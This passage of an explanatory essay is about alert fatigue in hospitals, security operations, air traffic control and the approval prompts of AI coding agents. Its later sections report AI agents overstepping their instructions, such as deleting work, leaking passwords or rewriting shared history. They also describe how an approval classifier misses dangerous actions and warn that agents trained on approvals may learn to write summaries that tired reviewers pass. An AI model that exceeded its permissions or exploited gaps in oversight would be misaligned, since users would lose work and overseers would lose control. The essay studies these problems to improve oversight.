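Most of these differences look like sensible judgement. Nurses responded faster when the alarm type was dangerous or the child had already needed help, and more slowly when a parent was there to call them. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that they reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average. That average covers at most 50 alarms, but it is hard to reconcile with nurses having become less responsive to alarms in general.

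Overload probably mattered as well. The study filmed 551 hours of care, so each child's monitor produced about 21 alarms an hour. A nurse with three such patients would get about 64 alarms an hour. If each check took two minutes, even a nurse who trusted every alarm could not keep up, because checking one hour's alarms would take more than two hours.

The gap between new and experienced nurses may arise because experience teaches nurses which alarms can wait, or because years of alarms wear them down. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested chronic alarm fatigue may matter more than exposure over a couple of hours. A study that compares two-hour periods could not detect the effect of chronic fatigue.

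Nurses in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms seem to use similar judgement. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) found in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* that the nurses responded to only a fraction of critical alarms, although they considered most of them useful. The odds of a response within 90 seconds rose by 15 per cent for every additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is a simple way to filter out brief disturbances, but it delays the response to a real emergency.

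### Feeling tired of alarms and ignoring them

Recent hospital studies often measure alert fatigue with questionnaires, but a nurse may feel worn out by alarms and still respond to them, or feel fine while ignoring them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some of the clinicians interviewed reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. On a questionnaire, they might report little fatigue even though the alerts no longer affected what they did.

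*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply accumulated with exposure, those who worked more should report more of it, but a survey of 70 people could miss a modest difference.

*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) measured response times before and after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue in two intensive care units, and found no improvement. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit, which could easily be chance, and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit, where the slowdown was significant in one of two statistical tests. But the analysis excluded responses slower than 20 seconds as extreme outliers, and those are the responses that matter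 most. Staff who already react within two seconds also have little room to improve.

### Repeated reminders to doctors

Doctors' computers also issue alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine. Clinicians dismiss many of these. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations. The first is that clinicians are overloaded, in which case they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The second is that they become desensitised, in which case they should accept a new alert often at first and then less and less.

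The data covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept each reminder. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the alert about the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference to acceptance.

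Only six new reminders had run long enough to test desensitisation. One showed an early peak and then a decline, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and more patients had probably already had the vaccine later in the season. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the results supported overload rather than desensitisation.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the number of visits in a year is a poor indicator of whether a doctor was in a hurry when an alert appeared. The study counted repeats as a sign of overload, but doctors might equally dismiss them because they have learned that repeats are uninformative, which is closer to distrust or probability matching. Clinicians dismissed a repeated reminder 88 per cent of the time if they had dismissed its first instance, compared with 52 per cent if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. Many of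 those later dismissals may have repeated a correct decision about the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues also cite evidence of desensitisation from a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) of alerts that invited doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Responses to the six reminders in New York showed no such decline, possibly because the clinicians were already largely desensitised by the thousands of reminders they received each year.

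Override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that overriding an alert may reflect a known exception, a duplicate or a justified clinical decision. A change in the rate can also mislead. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent. If the pharmacists had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70 of the remaining 500. The override rate would fall to 86 per cent without any change in how carefully they read the alerts.

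Removing alerts would still save time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large US health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per alert, hardly long enough to reconsider a prescription before closing the window.

### Security and cloud operations

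Analysts in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for intrusions, face a similar mixture of true, false and useless alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) as finding that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert explained by harmless local activity. Conklin and colleagues call this rational, but it becomes dangerous when an intruder's activity triggers an alert in one of the ignored classes.

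Conklin and colleagues give the example of a sailor monitoring the network on a submarine. A warning of a hidden intruder appears in the same list as one about outdated printer software. Some alerts are about problems the crew can't fix at sea, and others never clear because of the way the system was installed. These alerts may be accurate, but the sailor can learn nothing from them except to stop reading the list. Conklin and colleagues have not tested this scenario on operators. They also quote a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 83 per cent of them false. Vectra AI sells a remedy for the problem, and its survey recorded what staff said rather than how they responded to alerts.

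For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) counted the alerts from more than 200 cloud systems at a large internet company over nine days. Over 70 per cent of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Many alerts came from ordinary fluctuations crossing fixed thresholds, or from scheduled restarts that set off the same burst every night.

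Software that learned which alerts kept recurring regardless of failures removed about 95 per cent of them. At 200 alerts a minute, that leaves ten a minute, or about 14,400 a day, still far more than a person could read. The company's engineers accepted only 375 of the 1,174 changes to alert rules that the software proposed. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether engineers responded faster or more often to the remaining alerts, so the study does not show whether removing alerts reduced fatigue.

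### Air traffic controllers who did not cry wolf

The best-known study of the cry-wolf effect in real work found no such effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US centres. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47 per cent were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, as they should have if false alerts undermine the response to true ones. Their aircraft did not lose separation more often either. In many cases, controllers had acted before the alert.

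*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an FAA study, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of aircraft flying too low. Controllers ignored most of them without causing an operational error. Those handling aircraft between airports did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts and 91 per cent of the altitude warnings. Near airports, the figures were 44 and 61 per cent.

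The controllers mostly had nothing left to do in response to the alerts, though a hospital manager who saw such response rates would probably blame alert fatigue. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have resolved the situation or it had resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many unnecessary alerts might desensitise controllers, but they did not show that this had happened.

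The result of Wickens and colleagues deserves weight because they studied professionals at work and separated true alerts from false ones, which many hospital studies do not. But comparing five centres gives only five false-alert rates, and the centres may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result also conflicts with laboratory evidence from Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), who found that both false alarms and misses seriously harmed controllers' performance.

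### Why controllers and nurses may differ

The most likely explanation is that controllers do not depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on the same radar display, so they can judge a conflict for themselves, often before the system flags it. Their *r*₀ in the alert rule is therefore already high, and even complete distrust of the alert would change their behaviour very little. By contrast, a nurse in another room learns of a failing heartbeat only through the alarm. If she discounts it, nobody may notice until someone next checks on the patient.

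A controller can also check an alert in a second or two by looking at two symbols on the screen, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to walk to another. When a check takes almost no effort, even very unreliable alerts are worth checking.

The controllers' alerts were also better. Just over half of those in the study by Wickens and colleagues were true, whereas fewer than one in 200 alarms in the larger Philadelphia study were actionable. These standards differ, since a controller may already know about the conflict behind a true alert, but the gap is large. Even false conflict alerts usually involve two converging aircraft. Wickens and colleagues suggested that these alerts may improve controllers' awareness of the traffic, whereas a nurse learns nothing about a patient's heart from an alarm caused by a loose sensor.

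Urgency may matter too. In a simulation by Jurgensohn and colleagues (2001), described by Ruskin and colleagues, people watched for collisions between aircraft using alerts that were 70, 90 or 100 per cent reliable. Reliability made little difference to response times when the alert came five seconds before a collision and required an immediate response, but it affected them significantly when the alert came 15 seconds before and required only monitoring. The nurses' quick responses to lethal rhythm alarms fit the same pattern. People may keep responding to alerts that clearly require immediate action but neglect vaguer ones.

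A centre with much worse alerts would be a harder test. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace as false. The alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, so a failure to respond to a true one could be due to distrust but hardly to overload from alerts.

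The comparison suggests that the design of the rest of a drone supervisor's screen affects how much harm false alerts do. A supervisor who can see at a glance why the system issued an alert is in the controller's position, while one who gets only a tone and the words "drone 3" is closer to the nurse with the message on her phone.

### What a better fixed threshold would fix

Past alerts change how people respond to the next one, at least in the laboratory. Field evidence suggests that responses depend more on judgement learned from experience and lack of time than on a general loss of sensitivity to alerts. A better fixed rule for issuing alerts may therefore solve much of the problem.

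A better threshold helps most directly with learned distrust, because false and useless alerts cause it. Raising the heart rate limit from 130 to 150 for the patient in San Francisco would have prevented thousands of these alerts. The alert would still have been static, because the new limit depends on the patient, not the nurse. A fixed delay may also help. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87 per cent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have suppressed nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every longer episode by 30 seconds.

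The alert rule can account for the damage that false alerts do to trust. Suppose that each false alert lowers the supervisor's chance of acting on each of the next ten real failures by 0.1 percentage points. If each missed failure causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10 × 0.001 × 100 = 1, the same as the loss from the interruption itself. The threshold for the attentive supervisor then rises from a 2 per cent chance of failure to nearly 4 per cent, a correction that a designer can make once.

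Probability matching is harder to fix. The table again uses the drone rotors in calm weather, with one failure per 1,000. It assumes that the supervisor acts on a share of alerts equal to the share that are real, but cannot tell which ones are real. The share of failures she acts on is therefore the detection rate multiplied by the share of alerts that are real.

| Threshold | Failures that trigger an alert | Alerts that are real | Failures she acts on |
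|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 99.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Just above 123 | 95% | 9% | 8% |
| 130 | 84% | 38% | 32% |
| 136 | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| 140 | 50% | 94% | 47% |

A stricter threshold helps a great deal, but the supervisor still misses nearly half of all failures even with the best one. If she checked every alert, she could catch as many as 95 per cent with the threshold just above 123. Showing her the evidence behind each alert, or training her to check every alert of a dangerous type, would therefore help more than moving the threshold. Neither requires the system to have information about her state.

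A higher threshold reduces sensory habituation only by making the sound rarer. If habituation is the problem, a designer could vary the sound on a fixed schedule, although too many different sounds can confuse people.

A fixed threshold helps least during overload. It can lower the average number of alerts, but true alerts often arrive together, as they did at the Milford Haven refinery. A threshold high enough to keep alerts manageable in the worst ten minutes would miss too much during the rest of the day. More staff would help, as the nurses with a single patient showed.

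Fixed rules also handle repeated alerts poorly, because the same warning may be essential the first time and useless the second. If a hospital banned all repeats, a doctor who closed the first window by accident would never see the warning again. To do better, the system has to take account of what the doctor has already seen and decided.

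## Approval requests from AI agents

Approval requests are harder to ignore than the reminders doctors receive, because the machine stops until someone answers. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, can issue many such requests in a day. A developer who is tired of them will probably approve them without checking. This is *approval fatigue*, a form of alert fatigue.

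### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as running a command, and a program called the *harness* carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. A session can last hundreds of rounds. Before certain actions, the harness shows the developer the proposed command and waits for a yes or no.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These prompts are static alerts because they depend on the type of action and appear whether the developer is fresh or has just answered forty similar prompts. The threshold is also close to zero, since a command needs no sign of danger to trigger a prompt. Developers can add rules that always allow or always block particular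 commands, but those rules don't respond to the developer's state either.

Other companies set different rules for when an agent must ask for approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the default rules of six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Three asked before changing project files and three did not. Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including cases of deleted work and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative.

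An agent may request permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive developer might approve it. People rarely post about uneventful sessions, so their reports can't show how often approval fails, but they do show that inattention isn't the only reason it fails.

### The swapped command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to write code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same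 commands to a *classifier*, an AI model that judges whether to block an action.

According to Anthropic's figures, the testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Combining the testers' answers with the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and in Sorkin and Woods's model this correlation limits the value of a second detector.

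Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Premise 4 predicts this decline, and the evidence is cleaner than most hospital data because testers should have rejected every swapped command. But each tester saw only one swapped command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Long sessions also cause the vigilance decrement, however many prompts they contain.

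The low starting point matters more than the decline. If all the testers had matched the early rate, about 179 would have blocked the command and more than 870 would still have approved it. Fatigue within the session therefore accounts for only a small part of the failures. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts in their everyday work. Others may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, since they weren't working on their own projects. However, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

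The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers would catch if their own database were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was announcing its own classifier as a replacement for the prompts. These doubts matter less when comparing early and late prompts, because the testers had equally little at stake in both.

People have done much better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action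 blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. They had read a plain-language description of each action, bad actions were common, and they saw only 18 prompts in the whole session. Any of these differences could help to explain the better result.

Cutting the number of prompts did not help in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, who blocked 54 per cent of the unwanted ones. People in a third group set their own rules in advance and got about 11 prompts each, but only 40 per cent of the unwanted actions were blocked. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising, which weakens the comparison. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, the experiment gives no reason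 to expect people to check more carefully just because they get fewer prompts.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

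Like override rates in hospitals, approval rates alone can't show whether people are reviewing well. Suppose a developer rejects 30 of 1,000 commands, an approval rate of 97 per cent. If 30 were unwanted, the developer may have caught every one, but if 200 were unwanted, at least 170 got through.

The comparison with plans is less telling than it looks, because a plan contains many steps. If a user objected to each step with a probability of 3 per cent, independently of the others, and rejected any plan with an objectionable step, the rejection rate for a 16-step plan would be

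1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39.

The same standard could thus produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, which is unrelated to danger. The two kinds of request also differ in what they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts display a raw command on a single line, while abstract plans and previews of file changes give the user much more to judge.

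The number of users who turn off the prompts is better evidence that they are a burden. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Some of these users may have had good reason, such as running the agent in an isolated environment where it could do little damage.

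Developers report both fatigue and judgement. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Yet 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They seem to save their attention for the requests that matter most, like the nurses who hurried to lethal rhythm alarms.

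*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers who check the finished code may therefore pay little attention to the actions the agent takes while producing it, although a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu and colleagues note that approval without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They leave it to others to test the hypothesis that review becomes less careful over a session.

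Warning people about the risks may not be enough. Seventy per cent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

### How the classifier replaces the prompts

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Other companies have moved in this direction. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak cite approval fatigue as a reason for a similar feature in the coding tool Cursor.

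Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps. The agent can read and search files without approval, and it can make edits inside the project, which the developer can review and reverse later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the result.

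The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that flags suspicious actions and is set to block when in doubt. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

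In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry and doesn't interrupt the developer. This makes *c* in the alert rule very small, which justifies a low threshold for blocking. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available to answer, it ends the run instead.

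At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before being blocked twenty times. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps attempting risky actions or that the classifier is misjudging the project. The developer has much more reason to take such a prompt seriously than one that appears before every command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These percentages do not show in which mode such harm was more common overall, because the systems may flag the two modes at different rates.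 If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, both modes would have about six harmful flagged sessions per 10,000.

Users also choose the mode to suit the task. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The swapped-command test is better evidence, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

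Even there, the comparison was with people who were mostly not checking. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes ...".

### Adapting the alert or removing the supervisor

Auto mode is closer to adaptive automation, since the job of approving actions passes to a machine and returns to a person when blocks accumulate. It is not an adaptive alert in the sense of premise 6, because the classifier takes account of what the developer asked for but has no information about whether she is tired, busy or asleep, and the limits of three and twenty blocks are the same for everyone. By Baum and Laux's test, the developer moves from being in the loop to being on it, as long as she can still step in.

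AI agents often work with nobody watching. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If the classifier had wrongly allowed a command that night, nobody would have had a chance to stop it.

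How much protection this removes depends on what the person would have caught. Asking before every command makes *d*, the share of failures that set off an alert, equal to 1. But in Anthropic's test, *a*, the share of those failures on which the person acted, was only 0.136. A developer would have to block more than 89 per cent of the dangerous commands to beat the classifier by herself. Someone might manage this for ten minutes on a database she knows well, but very few people are likely to manage it all day.

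Stopping dangerous commands is only part of a supervisor's job. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Reading each command before approving it is tedious, but it gives developers some idea of where the work is going, which they have to find out another way if there are no prompts.

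Developers can also oversee agents in ways other than answering approval requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Experienced users seem to shift between them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small.

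A developer can also keep the prompts she considers worth answering. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that explicit "ask" rules apply before the classifier. For example, a team could require a person to approve every deletion from a customer database and leave other actions to the classifier. These prompts would still be static, but they would be few, and they would concern decisions where the person might have information that the classifier lacks.

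Manual approval after a series of blocks is harder to do well. A developer who returns in the morning to an agent that has reached the limit on blocks has to work out what it was trying to do, why the classifier blocked it and what has changed overnight. She is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, who is called in by an alarm without having followed the process.

### Sustaining the reviewer

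Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want agent developers and the organisations that use agents to give human attention and skill the same priority as the agent's abilities. They accept some automatic approval, and recommend specifying in advance what an agent may do without asking, automating checks that need no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Auto mode partly fits this description. The disagreement is over how much effort to put into the human judgement that remains.

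Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to important decisions. A reviewer might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption her approval depends on. Organisations should also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI so that they keep their skills. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

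They also want organisations to measure the quality of oversight. It is a warning sign if people spend less and less time on each review while the approval rate stays the same, or if a reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. *Canaries* are test cases with known answers, hidden in ordinary work, and a reviewer who gets them wrong may need a break or retraining. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary. One missed canary means little, but a reviewer who normally catches 90 per cent of them has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row.

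Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions as they happen. To the objection that better explanations may be enough, they reply that users rarely read explanations closely and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports the claim that users rarely read closely: 42 per cent of respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their proposals as a package, and they acknowledge evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

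Approval fatigue can also distort what a system learns from. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company trains its agents on approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve with little scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. If software stopped asking about file deletions because a developer had approved the last fifty, it might be learning from her fatigue rather than her preference.

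Users already adjust their oversight themselves, with mixed results. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked its output less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task was dull or the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, to save effort for more important work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

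Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have given little warning. Time spent was a better clue, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

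A visible failure seemed to restore participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. If the pattern holds, canaries will be more useful for measuring attention than for restoring it, because a reviewer who has just failed one may relax again after a single uneventful task. Keeping reviewers alert would take so many canaries that they could become tiring.

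## How an adaptive alert works

To adapt its alerts, a drone company's software has to estimate the supervisor's state and change something in response. Premise 5 of the argument is that software can make this estimate well enough to act on it. Researchers have proposed ways of doing so since the 1990s but have tested most of them only on simulated people.

### What can change

An adaptive alert can change its threshold, timing, form or recipient, and each change has a different risk. Raising the threshold suppresses some true warnings permanently, while delaying them only makes them late, so a mistaken delay usually does less harm. Changing the form loses no information but does little to help someone who has no time to act. If the alert goes to a colleague instead, that person may have time to act but need a minute to work out what the drone is doing.

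The machine's fallback can change as well, so that a drone waits for instructions when the supervisor is free and lands by itself when she is overloaded. This is adaptive automation rather than an adaptive alert, because a decision passes from her to the machine. Delaying a low-battery warning is only an adaptive alert, because it changes what she sees but not her job. Changing when the software requests approval does both. If a low-risk flight no longer needs her approval, the machine has to decide whether it takes off, so raising the threshold for a request always hands some decisions to the machine.

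When a supervisor adjusts an alert herself, for example by muting minor warnings for ten minutes, the new setting stays fixed until someone changes it again. She may know things about her own state that no sensor can detect. But she has to realise that she is overloaded and change the setting when she has the least time to do it, and she may forget to change it back.

### What can trigger the change

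The simplest trigger is *elapsed load*, such as the number of alerts the supervisor has handled. Software can count these alerts exactly, but it needs an assumption about how they affect her. *Task phase* is also easy to detect. Airliners hold back many minor warnings during take-off, when the pilots are sure to be busy.

*Gaze* gives more direct information. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, placed an eye tracker in front of the main map in a simulated military command centre. The screen showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only if the commander did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. In a trial with 25 military students, the benefit depended on the order of the sessions. The researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker properly for two students. Like the camera in Uber's test cars, even a well-calibrated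 tracker cannot detect whether a person's mind is wandering.

*Physiological* signs such as heart rate and brain activity may reveal overload that gaze does not. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work that identified workload with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but the method required eye tracking and sensors worn on the body. *Surrounding conditions*, such as the traffic around a driver, can be measured without a sensor on the person, but the same traffic may overload one driver and not another.

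The rotor example shows roughly how accurate an estimate has to be. Suppose the supervisor is overloaded a fifth of the time and attentive otherwise, and the software switches between the best thresholds for those two states. The table compares the net benefit of switching with that of the best single threshold, assuming the software is equally accurate in both states.

| Estimate of her state is correct | Interrupting her when overloaded costs 6 | Interrupting her when overloaded costs 15 |
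|---|---|---|
| Always | +4% | +11% |
| 90% of the time | +2% | +6% |
| 79% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | −2% | −5% |

With these invented figures, software that sets the threshold by guessing whether she is overloaded does worse than a well-chosen fixed alert if it guesses wrong more than about a fifth of the time. But it can take both possibilities into account. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she is overloaded, it can use the threshold that does best on average given those odds. When the sensors provide no information, that is the best fixed threshold, so adapting does no harm as long as the probabilities are right.

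### Interrupting now or later

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) uses probabilities in this way, with email as its main example. Its method compares the harm of interrupting someone now with the harm of letting a message wait.

The software first uses the calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, the program on the screen, and keyboard and mouse activity to estimate what the user is doing. A *Bayesian network*, a model that combines uncertain clues, turns these into a probability *p*ⱼ for each activity *j*, such as writing or browsing. If *c*ⱼ is how much an alert disrupts activity *j*, the expected disruption is the sum of *p*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ over all activities.

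Next, a classifier estimates how urgent the message is from its wording, sender and recipients. This gives *k*, the expected loss for each minute of delay. Finally, the software estimates *T*, the number of minutes until the user would check for messages anyway. An alert now saves *T* minutes of delay, so its net value is

*k* × *T* − Σ *p*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ,

and the software issues the alert if this is above zero.

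Here is an example with invented numbers. A message has a 20 per cent chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay causes a loss of 2 if it is urgent and 0.1 if it is not, so the expected loss is 0.48 a minute. There is a 60 per cent chance that the user is writing, when an interruption causes a loss of 15, and a 40 per cent chance that she is browsing, when it causes a loss of 2. The expected loss from an alert is therefore 9.8. If she would not otherwise check her messages for another 25 minutes, an alert prevents an expected loss of 12 and is worth issuing. If she would check in 15 minutes, an alert prevents a loss of only 7.2, so the software does not issue one. If a second message of the same kind arrives, a single alert about both would prevent a loss of 14.4, which may justify the interruption.

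The formula seems to favour interrupting her even if she will be free in two minutes. Horvitz and colleagues deal with this by letting *T* include the expected wait until an interruption would barely disturb her. If the software would deliver the message in two minutes anyway, interrupting her now saves only 0.96.

A constant loss per minute suits many emails but not a failing rotor, where a delay may do no harm until the drone crashes. The general form of the method allows losses that change over time.

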